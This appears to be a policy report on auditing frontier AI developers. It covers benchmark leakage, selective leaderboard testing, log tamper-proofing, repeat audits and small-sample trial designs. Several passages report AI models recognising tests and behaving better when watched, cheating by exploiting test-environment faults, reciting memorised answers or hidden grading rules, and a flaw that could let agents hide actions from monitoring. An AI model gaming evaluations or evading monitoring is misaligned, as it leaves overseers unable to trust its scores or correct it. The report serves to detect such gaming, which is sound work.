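Keeping a test secret from the developer does not stop the model from recognizing it as a test. The Federal Reserve could run its stress tests with formulas that no bank had seen, but an AI model has to read a question to answer it, and the question itself may look like a test.

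### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers widely used to report how well their models write code. To solve each problem, the model must fix a real fault in one of 12 open-source projects, and the fix must pass hidden tests. But the original programmers' fixes are public, and many developers train their models on public code.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that led the company to stop reporting scores on the test, which it had released in 2024. To look for leaked answers, OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem's wording.

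The audit also found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems reviewed. OpenAI chose problems that one of its earlier models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The most common flaw was a check that required something the problem did not mention, such as a function with a particular name.

The flaws made the leak matter more because a model that has never seen the original fix can write a correct one and still fail by choosing a different name, while a model that has memorized the original passes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled when the project had introduced the feature that the checks required.

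The 82 flawed problems (59.4% of 138) make up about 16% of the whole set. If no model could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. A small gain at that level may reflect memorization as much as skill.

This is evidence of leakage rather than deliberate gaming. OpenAI attributes the leakage to the test's public sources, and nothing in its audit shows that a developer deliberately trained on the test. OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found less leakage. After a later audit, it estimated that about 30% of the replacement's tasks were broken too.

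### Who could see the FrontierMath problems

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems produced by the research organisation Epoch AI. The problems were new and mostly unpublished, so they were less likely to appear in public training data. The dispute was about one developer's access to them.

OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems in the FrontierMath test, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI can see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI set aside. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about the arrangement.

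In the discussion of the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on FrontierMath material. Neither the post nor Epoch AI's comment contains evidence that OpenAI broke this promise, so the case shows only an opportunity for gaming. Outsiders can't check a verbal agreement, and a promise not to train on a test doesn't stop a developer from using the test to choose between versions of a model.

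The case also gives some support to the view that opacity makes people suspicious. Epoch AI acknowledged that its poor communication had led to "questions and concerns" among contributors, researchers and the public. They were suspicious because they had not known who paid for the problems and who could read them. Epoch AI could have disclosed both without revealing the problems themselves.

### Testing in private and publishing the best score

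Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people enter a question, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers could test unreleased models there without publishing the scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in one month before releasing its Llama 4 models.

A developer can gain from this even if all its versions are equally good. Suppose it submits 27 identical copies of a model, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. If four times as many people vote, the standard deviation halves and the advantage falls to about 10 points.

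Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where several of them worked. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was only noise. That is true, but a developer that is allowed to discard the lower score can benefit from noise. Arena also estimated the advantage at only about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said it fades as new votes arrive. The arithmetic above also gives 11 points for 50 copies if the typical error is about 5 points. The two sides therefore seem to disagree mainly about how long an inflated score lasts.

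Arena argues, more persuasively, that private testing leads to real improvement by helping developers find their best model. Choosing among versions is gaming only when the chosen version scored higher by luck rather than because it was better. Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they could not tell how much Meta's selection reflected quality and how much it reflected luck. Arena also disputes that it favoured large companies, saying that its policy was public and any developer could submit several versions.

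The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first reply skipped the central point, that companies could publish their best score and quietly drop the rest. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions. Arena instead planned that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. This would reduce the effect of luck, but readers would still not see the discarded scores.

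### How held-out tests wear out

The usual remedy for leakage is a held-out test, which the evaluator keeps away from the developer and out of training data. How well this works depends on who holds the items. OpenAI receives the questions but not the answers for FrontierMath's 50 reserved problems. That is safer than full access, but a company with enough mathematicians could work out many of the answers itself.

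A held-out test also becomes less secret each time an evaluator uses it. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the questions have to pass through those computers. Developers on Chatbot Arena collect users' questions this way, and Singh and colleagues found that Cohere's share of the questions rose from 5.9% with one model version on the site to 19.4% with three. In a separate experiment, they raised a model's success rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9% by increasing the share of Arena data in its training from zero to 70%. The extra data did little to improve the model's performance on other tasks, which suggests that the model had mostly learned the test. Arena objects that a computer rather than human voters judged the related test.

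Suppose each use of a held-out test carries a 5% chance that the developer keeps the questions, deliberately or by accident. After ten uses, the chance that the questions have leaked is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An evaluator can reduce this risk by making the developer promise not to store the questions, as Brundage and colleagues propose, or by technically preventing the developer from reading them. Replacing some of the questions after each use also helps, but good questions are expensive to write.

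A developer that learns its score after every attempt can fit its model to the test without seeing the questions, by keeping the changes that raised the score and dropping the others. Limiting the number of attempts would slow this down.

### Errors in a secret test

Secrecy also makes it harder to find mistakes. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), the paper that introduced the test, reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

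Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that all models scored higher on the corrected version, but their ranking stayed similar. The errors therefore did little harm to comparisons between models. They would matter more in a safety audit, where an evaluator might require stronger safeguards once a model passes a certain score. Wrong answers in the answer key can make a model look less capable than it is, so the safeguards could arrive too late.

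Secrecy does not fully explain these errors, since SWE-bench Verified was public and also had many flaws. But OpenAI could publish examples of the faulty programming problems, and any programmer can check whether OpenAI was right. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the 338 problems that remain in FrontierMath, so outsiders largely have to trust its corrections.

OpenAI was one of the few outside organisations that could have spotted the mistakes. A developer in that position has more reason to report errors that lower its models' scores than errors that raise them. Barr predicts the same "one-way ratchet" for banks. Independent specialists who review the test items confidentially would be more neutral. Epoch AI already pays people for finding errors.

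Some tests don't need a secret answer key. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 problems that no mathematician had solved by August 2026. The problems are public, but they had no known solutions that could leak. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

But this kind of test also becomes less useful as solutions are published. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* lists solutions found elsewhere, partly because published solutions may end up in the training data of later models. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which solved many of the 68 problems at once. The approach also works only where a computer can check the answer, and a computer can't check much of what a safety auditor wants to know, such as whether a model would deceive its users.

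### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench* by showing models the records of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asking which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use. Guessing gives a score of 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

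The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. If this continues, evaluators will find it harder to surprise each new generation of models.

These scores show what models can recognise when asked directly, but not how often a model thinks about the question unprompted or whether it then acts differently. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit, provided that the models answered honestly, which nobody has verified. Their examples of real use also came from public sources and may differ from the conversations a company's model normally has.

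Some models mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite research in which training aimed only at making OpenAI's o3 more capable led it to reason about how it was being assessed. Developers can therefore produce evaluation awareness without intending to. Counting remarks probably understates this awareness, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

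A rise like this could make a model look safer when nothing else about it has changed. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. Evaluators will see it misbehave in 8% of tests if it recognises 20% of them, but in only 2% if it recognises 80%. They might conclude that training had removed three-quarters of the misbehaviour, although the model would still misbehave in 10% of real tasks.

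Real models are unlikely to be this consistent. Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave worse in a test because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. However, they cite several experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness changed models' behaviour in ways relevant to safety. These experiments are better evidence than a correlation would be that recognising a test can affect the result.

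*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes how an outside organisation declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. Declining was useful because readers then knew not to rely on a reassuring score.

### Three scores for one model

Models can also game a test by cheating on its tasks rather than by behaving better than usual. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended.

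The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. Counting cheating attempts as failures may understate what the model could have done without cheating, while counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

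This is clearer evidence of gaming than any of the developer cases, because METR could observe what the model did. It doesn't show that OpenAI wanted the model to cheat, and METR notes that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Because the model gamed the tests, METR had to rely on the general trend in AI and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI to judge the model's capability, which made METR more dependent on OpenAI.

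METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so obvious, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might only have learned to avoid detection. It says that a conventional test before release cannot show whether this has happened. An evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

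Evaluators can make tests harder for models to recognise by making them more like ordinary use. Keeping the test items secret would not help with this. Li and colleagues recommend publishing each test's results with a measure of how recognisable the test is. Records of real use would also help, as Zou's satellite data did with air pollution.

### What an AI auditor should hide

In an AI audit, the case for secrecy is strongest for test items, because even an accidental leak can inflate a score. When the auditor retires an item, it should publish the item so that outsiders can look for mistakes, unless publication would be dangerous.

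The standard should be public. A developer that knows its model must not help people build weapons can comply by training the model to refuse such requests in general. To train the model to refuse only the test questions, the developer would have to know what they are.

Most of the auditor's methods should be public too, including how many versions of a model the developer tried, who owns the test, who has seen it and how the auditor scores cheating. Readers could make sense of METR's three estimates because METR explained the rule behind each. But published descriptions may enter training data and help later models recognise tests. An auditor can limit this risk by explaining how it scores a test without publishing full transcripts, and by withholding details that would help a model avoid monitoring.

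The auditor should also give reasons for a failure, even if that means revealing part of the test. An auditor with 200 questions could reveal ten after each audit and write ten new ones to replace them. Replacing 5% of the test each time seems reasonable, since it lets the developer check and contest the decision.

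## How to measure gaming and trust in an AI audit

An auditor who sees only a developer's test scores can't tell a safer model from one that has been trained to pass the test. To detect gaming, she needs to measure the same thing a second time, in a way the developer could not prepare for. AI researchers already use one such measure, and economists have tested another on factories. The others in this table are proposals adapted from other fields and still need to be tested at an AI developer.

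| Measure | What it compares | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-test gap | Scores on disclosed and held-out items | Existing AI tests |
| Log-window gap | Use of a safety control in announced weeks and in other weeks | Proposal, adapted from air pollution research |
| Repeat audit | The findings of two auditors | Field experiment on Indian factories |
| Warranted trust | Trust in good audits and in bad ones | Proposal, adapted from a definition of trust in AI |
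| Self-reporting share | Incidents the developer reported first and all known incidents | Proposal |

### Comparing disclosed and held-out items

Suppose an auditor writes 400 test items, gives the developer 200 of them and keeps the other 200. The developer's model later gets 92% of the disclosed items right and 84% of the held-out ones, a gap of 8 percentage points. Some of this may be luck, because a different 400 items would have produced slightly different scores. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary, is

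√(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 200 + 0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.032

or about 3.2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from roughly 2 to 14 points. The auditor can be fairly confident that the gap is real, but not that it is large.

A test of this size could easily miss a smaller gap. By the standard formula, also used in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), a study has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2.8 standard errors, which is about 9 points here. To have the same chance of detecting a 4-point gap, the auditor would need about 1,000 items in each set.

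She should write all the items first and then assign them to the two sets at random. If she disclosed her first 200 and held back the rest, the later items might be harder, and even an honest model would score lower on them. *Excess Separability* (2026) compares random splits with splits by date, using a classifier that had no access to the AI model under test. On items split at random, the classifier could hardly tell the two halves apart (it scored 0.508 to 0.515, where guessing gives 0.5). On items split by date, it scored about 0.86. Sets that a classifier can tell apart this easily may also differ in difficulty.

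If ten questions concern the same document, a developer that sees five of them learns something about the other five. The auditor should therefore assign all ten to the same set, and treat them as closer to one observation than ten when she calculates the standard error.

Without a held-out set, an auditor could try comparing models trained before the test became public with models trained after. This rarely works, because new models soon outnumber old ones. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* covers data on 12 models and 11 tests, and for nine of the tests, none of the models was old enough to serve as a clean comparison.

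### What a gap can and can't show

A model can score differently on disclosed and undisclosed items even if it has trained on neither. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, describe a test from Meta with 615 public problems and 205 private ones. They scored the models while all 820 problems were still private, so no model could have trained on any of them. The typical difference between a model's two ability scores was 0.13 units, and one in 20 models had a difference of about 0.45 or more, on a leaderboard that spans roughly three units. An auditor could measure this baseline by giving both sets to models that have seen neither. If these models scored 3 points higher on the disclosed items, only 5 of the 8 points in the example would need another explanation.

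Patel and colleagues plan to review any model whose gap exceeds two standard errors. They report 47 combinations of model and settings, and chance alone would trigger about two reviews among them, so exceeding the threshold is a reason to investigate but does not prove gaming.

A gap too large for chance may still come from published items leaking into training data by accident, a risk that *M-GATE* (2026) also points out. An AI agent can also find the questions and answers online during the test, which *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) calls search-time contamination. The auditor can prevent this by cutting off the agent's internet access. Both problems inflate the disclosed score, so the auditor should discount it, but neither is grounds for accusing the developer of cheating.

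Corrections can also create a gap between scores on the disclosed and held-out items. Outsiders will spot mistakes in the disclosed items, while right answers to flawed held-out items will continue to be marked wrong. Both sets therefore need the same review, and any later correction to one should prompt a similar check of the other.

A small gap between scores on disclosed and held-out items doesn't prove that nobody gamed the test. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French and English models, some of which were deliberately trained on test items. Their scores also rose on some tests left out of the training data, by up to 17 points on one. If practising the disclosed items raises both scores, the gap doesn't show the increase they share. That increase is a problem only if the model does no better in real use, which neither set can show. The gap also can't reveal evaluation awareness,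 because a model that recognises both sets as tests can behave equally well on both.

Developers can also train on imitations of a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing", and reserves "benchleaking" for cases where the test items themselves enter the training data. Auditors can look for either by slightly altering familiar tasks. After such changes to 89 programming tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are less conclusive than a gap between randomly assigned sets, because the altered tasks may be harder. Testing programmers who had seen neither version could show whether the altered tasks are harder.

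A model's output sometimes shows signs of gaming, such as rules that the hidden tests check but the task does not mention. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and did not mention vocal ranges. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden tests checked. An automatic judge found that the model had stated hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. A person should still read these cases, because a model trained on music might guess a conventional vocal range.

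The auditor can use a similar check to find out whether her held-out items have leaked. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a test question and then wrote out the next questions in the same test, with their answers. If a model did this with held-out items, it would probably score too well on both sets, and the gap between the two scores would be too small.

### Comparing announced weeks with other weeks

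An auditor can't tell from a model's test scores whether the developer's staff follow safety procedures between audits. She could check by comparing weeks she announces in advance with unannounced weeks whose logs she reads later, much as Zou used satellites to measure air quality on days without monitoring.

Comparing one week with another works for controls that leave a record each time someone uses them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, include access controls, monitoring and incident response among the systems auditors could examine. They expect these controls to change more slowly than the models, which makes the comparison easier.

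| Control | What the log should record | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Each copy, who made it and who approved it | Copies with prior approval |
| Monitoring of AI agents | Each alert and when somebody reviewed it | Alerts reviewed on time |
| Safety tests before staff use a new model | Test results and the time of first use | Models tested before first use |
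| Incident response | When staff detected the problem and what they did next | Steps completed on time |

Suppose the auditor picks 24 weeks of the year at random, then randomly chooses 12 of them to announce. Staff review 97% of alerts on time in the announced weeks and 88% in the others. Because she chose which weeks to announce at random, the announcement probably caused most of the 9-point gap.

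She should calculate the uncertainty from the 24 weekly percentages, even if the logs contain thousands of alerts, because one outage can delay every review in a week. If the weekly percentages have a standard deviation of 6 points, the 95% interval for the gap is roughly 4 to 14 points.

The comparison may underestimate how much staff relax under ordinary audits. A developer that knows the auditor may read any week's logs has a reason to follow the procedure every week. Logs from before the developer agreed to the arrangement would better show its usual behaviour.

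#### Making logs hard to change

KPMG could rework its audit papers because it had 45 days to finalise them. An AI developer could do the same with its logs. One safeguard is for the developer to send the auditor a "hash" of each day's log, which is a short code that a computer calculates from the file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. The auditor can't read the log from its hash, but when she later receives the log, she can check that nobody has altered it. She should choose which weeks to examine only after she has the hashes.

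A hash can't reveal an event that was never logged. To find missing entries, the auditor can compare the log with records from an outside party, such as a cloud provider. She can also arrange harmless test events, such as an agent attempting a forbidden action, and check whether they appear in the log. The AI agents must not be able to edit the logs, since METR and Redwood found a flaw that could have let OpenAI's agents hide actions from the company's monitoring system.

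Logs can be accurate and still misleading. An employee who approves 50 alerts in a minute has met the review deadline but probably hasn't read them. If some of the test events clearly need action, the auditor can count how many of those the staff approve.

### A second auditor in Gujarat

The measures so far depend on the auditor being honest, which repeat audits can check. The best evidence for repeat audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had hired and paid private auditors since 1996. The auditors visited three times a year and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the required samples.

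Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform of this system with the regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new rules for two years. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

- A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
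- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings. Everyone knew the percentage, but the engineers arrived unannounced.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched these back-checks.

Near the end of the second year, engineers also back-checked some of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that they might. Duflo and colleagues could therefore compare reported pollution with independent readings in both groups.

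| Finding | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings for airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limit in auditors' reports, compared with back-checks (all pollutants) | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of particle readings exceeded the limit, while back-checks found that 59% did. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at plants under the new rules. This suggests that the reform changed how auditors behaved, rather than just attracting more honest ones.

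Auditors arranged their visits in advance, but back-checks were unannounced and typically came ten days later. Some plants may therefore have cut their pollution for the auditor's visit, which would explain part of the difference between the two readings. But it is hard to see how so many plants could have brought their pollution to just below the limit, so invented readings are a better explanation for most of the difference.

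About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than plants under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of this came from cleaner waste water (down 0.30), and the fall in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. The overall estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14.

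The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Better audits improved behaviour where the regulator acted on them. The worst polluters, who had the most to fear from an honest report, cut back most. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

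Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but they began at the same time for all the plants under the new rules. Gujarat has since adopted random assignment across the state. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software chose each plant's auditor from 2015 so that neither auditors nor officials could influence the choice.

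### Repeating part of an AI audit

To check for bias in an AI audit, a second auditor could repeat a random fifth of the checks without telling the first auditor which ones. The direction of any disagreements would be more informative than the disagreements alone, since two honest experts can read the same evidence differently. Suppose the auditors disagree on 20 of 100 repeated checks. If the first auditor was more favourable to the developer in 10 of them and less favourable in the other 10, the cause is probably ordinary error. If she was more favourable in 18, ordinary error is a poor explanation, because it would make her more favourable in 18 or more only about once in 5,000 times.

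The second auditor needs to examine the same system that the first one examined. A factory's equipment changes little in ten days, but Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. The developer would therefore have to keep a copy of the model, its settings and the relevant logs for the repeat audit.

Both auditors might also agree on an inflated score because they used a test that the developer had practised, so the second auditor should bring her own held-out items. She also should not depend on the developer for future access. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could also choose and pay the second auditor.

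### Three groups, three kinds of trust

An average trust score for an AI audit would hide differences between groups that rely on the audit for different things. A developer's employees need to know whether they can speak safely, evaluators whether they can trust the information the developer gives them, and the public whether the audit's conclusion is right. The procedural justice scales used with nursing homes and taxpayers would suit the first two groups, who deal with the process directly. People's survey answers are easier to interpret alongside their behavior.

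| Group | What to ask | What to observe | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | If you told the auditor about a failed safeguard, would you expect to suffer for it? | How many staff approach the auditor without being asked | What happened to staff who spoke to auditors before |
| Evaluators | Have you softened a finding to protect your access? | How much of the developer's evidence they accept without checking | How often that evidence proves wrong |
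| Public | Would you rely on this audit's conclusion? | Whether insurers charge less after a good audit | Errors found by repeat audits |

An outside organisation should collect the staff survey answers and publish only totals for large groups. If the employer can read the answers, employees who fear it won't say so, and in a team of six, a few details about someone's job can identify them. The organisation should survey staff before and after any change in the rules, since a single survey can't show whether the change affected trust.

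A survey experiment would be a more useful measure of public trust than asking people whether they trust AI audits in general. Researchers could randomly assign each person to read a summary of either a thorough audit or a weak one, both with the same favourable conclusion. If people trust the two audits equally, the summaries don't give them what they need to judge an audit's quality.

### Incidents the developer reported first

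Developers that trust an overseer should also volunteer more about their problems, because they have less reason to hide them if they expect a fair hearing. One way to measure this is the share of known incidents that the developer reported before anyone else found them. If 20 incidents come to light in a year and the developer was first to report 12, its share is 60%. With so few incidents, the 95% interval is wide, roughly 39% to 78%.

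Measuring the share of known incidents that a developer reported itself has a serious flaw, because nobody can count incidents that stay hidden. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents. The first reports six, and outsiders discover two of the other four, so its share is six out of eight, or 75%. The second reports three, and outsiders discover one of the other seven. Its share is three out of four, also 75%, although it concealed seven incidents and the first developer concealed four.

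An auditor can estimate how many incidents a developer failed to report by checking logs from randomly chosen weeks. If she examines a quarter of the year's weeks and finds three unreported incidents, a rough estimate for the whole year is 12. She should also define in advance what counts as an incident and how to rate its seriousness. Otherwise a developer could raise the share of incidents it reports by reporting dozens of trivial faults.

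A high share may not reflect trust, since a developer may report promptly because the law requires it or because it expects someone else to find out. The auditor could partly separate these motives by looking at incidents that the law doesn't cover and that outsiders were unlikely to discover. Reporting those is better evidence that the developer expects fair treatment.

### When more trust is a bad result

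Suppose researchers ask people to rate their trust in audits from 0 to 10 under two disclosure rules. The researchers already know from repeat audits which of the original audits were accurate.

| Disclosure rule | Trust in accurate audits | Trust in inaccurate audits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| New | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Average trust rises by three points under the new rule, but people can no longer tell an accurate audit from an inaccurate one. They would rely on both equally, which could make them less safe than before. A friendlier report could have this effect, as the Australian tax office's sympathetic letter suggests.

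A large difference between the two middle columns is the better result. Brundage and colleagues call the goal "well-calibrated trust", and measuring it requires evidence of audit quality from sources other than the people surveyed. Repeat audits provide some of this evidence, and matched-test and log-window gaps provide more if the auditors concluded that the developer's scores were reliable or that its staff followed the rules.

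Low trust can also be correct. Before the experiment in Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable, and the back-checks confirmed this. A campaign to restore confidence in those audits would have made people's beliefs less accurate. After the reform, the regulator had good reason to trust the reports more.

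## How to compare disclosure rules when there are few developers

Gujarat's regulator tested new audit rules in an experiment with 473 polluting plants. An overseer of frontier AI might have only six developers, which is too few to get reliable results by randomly assigning each one to a disclosure rule.

In that experiment, the overseer draws lots to put three developers under a more open regime and the other three under a more secretive one. Suppose that a year later, all three developers in the open group comply better than any in the secretive group. No result could favour openness more, but there are only 20 ways to choose three developers from six:

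6! ÷ (3! × 3!) = 20

If the regime made no difference, a random draw would still put the three best developers in the open group one time in 20. The p-value, or the chance of a result at least this strong when the regime has no effect, is therefore 0.05. This is a one-sided test, which counts only results that favour openness. Since people disagree about whether openness helps or harms, the test should also count the opposite result, with the three worst developers in the open group. This doubles the p-value to 0.10, so even the strongest possible result would miss the usual 5% threshold.

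With three open developers and three others, a perfect split between the groups is also unlikely. If developers' compliance follows a bell curve and openness raises it by one standard deviation, all three open developers will comply better than all three others only about 26% of the time. If the effect is twice as large, this will happen about 62% of the time.

*School-Based Sexual and Reproductive Health Services for Prevention of Adolescent Pregnancy*, a report on a Ugandan health trial, cites a minimum of four groups in each arm of a trial, or six matched pairs. Randomly splitting eight developers into two equal arms would allow 70 possible assignments, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value would be 0.029. But an overseer can't create two more frontier developers, and adding smaller companies would make the groups less alike.

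Standard statistical tests can too often find effects that don't exist when a policy applies to only a few units. *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) simulated applying a policy with no effect to three units and comparing them with 100 others. A common test gave false alarms 22% of the time instead of the intended 5%. *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (Hagemann, 2018) presents a test that performs well with three treated and three untreated groups if each group is large. An AI developer's logs could supply thousands of observations, but these would mainly make the estimates for each company more precise, and the open group might still contain the company with the best security team.

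### Drawing lots within each developer

A guide to trials on groups of people, *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, advises randomising at the lowest level possible, such as hospital wards instead of whole hospitals. At an AI developer, the equivalent of a ward could be a single safety control, such as the monitoring of AI agents.

Suppose each of six developers has eight such controls, and the overseer randomly chooses four at each developer to put under open rules. There are 70 possible choices at each developer and 70⁶, or about 118 billion, across all six. The overseer compares open and closed controls at the same developer, so a generally careful developer can't distort the result.

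This design fails if what one team learns changes how another behaves. Suppose openness raises compliance by 6 percentage points for the open controls and, because staff talk to each other, by 4 points for the closed ones. The trial would then show an effect of only 2 points. The overseer can reduce this spillover by treating controls run by the same team as one unit, though that leaves fewer units to compare. The overseer can't remove an effect on the whole company, such as when a chief executive resents one unexplained decision and tells every team to stop cooperating.

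The overseer could instead randomly assign a disclosure rule to each new model release, and compare releases audited under different rules. This works for advance notice of audit dates, because the overseer can announce one audit and not the next. Disclosure of test criteria is harder to study this way, because a developer that has read the scoring guide for one model will still know it when training another.

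### Opening up at staggered dates

For disclosures that an overseer can't take back, every developer could start under closed rules and move to open ones on a different date. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. If there were six developers and one switched every four months, in random order, all of them would be under open rules after two years. There are 720 possible orders, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/720, or about 0.001.

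In each four-month period, the overseer compares developers that have switched with those still waiting. It can also compare each developer with its own past, but AI companies change quickly, and a new generation of models could alter compliance at every developer at once. Athey and Imbens (2018) show in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* that when the switch dates are random, a standard before-and-after comparison with a control group gives an unbiased estimate of a weighted average of the effects.

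Developers can still bias the comparison by preparing for the switch in advance. Ideally, participants wouldn't know when they will switch, according to *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine*, but in practice they may want time to prepare. If a developer starts preparing two months early, its results under closed rules will look better than they should.

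Analysis is also difficult with so few participants. A simulation study, *Minimum number of clusters and comparison of analysis methods*, found that with few groups, none of the common methods for stepped-wedge trials was both unbiased and able to keep false positives at 5%. The planned analyses of a real trial, HiSTORIC, gave conflicting results, which *Divergent confidence intervals among pre-specified analyses in the HiSTORIC stepped wedge trial* attributes to a combination of rare events, few sites, a short randomisation phase and departures from the schedule. An AI trial that counted only serious incidents would probably have the same trouble, so it should measure something that happens every week.

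### Showing people different versions of one finding

A study of public trust can recruit many participants. The survey experiment that shows each person either a thorough audit or a weak one could also randomly assign people to see either the verdict with full reasons or the verdict alone. Disclosing reasons helps if it widens the gap in trust between the two audits.

Detecting this takes a large sample. If trust ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2.5, researchers need about 2,200 people for each of the four versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a widening of 0.3 points. Detecting a 0.3-point difference in average trust between two versions takes about half as many people per version, but average trust is the less useful measure.

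A similar experiment could test redaction. All participants would read a report with the same passages removed, but only some would also see the evaluator's note on how the cuts affected its conclusions. If the note lowered trust only where the missing evidence mattered, that would be a good reason for every contract to give evaluators the right to publish such a note.

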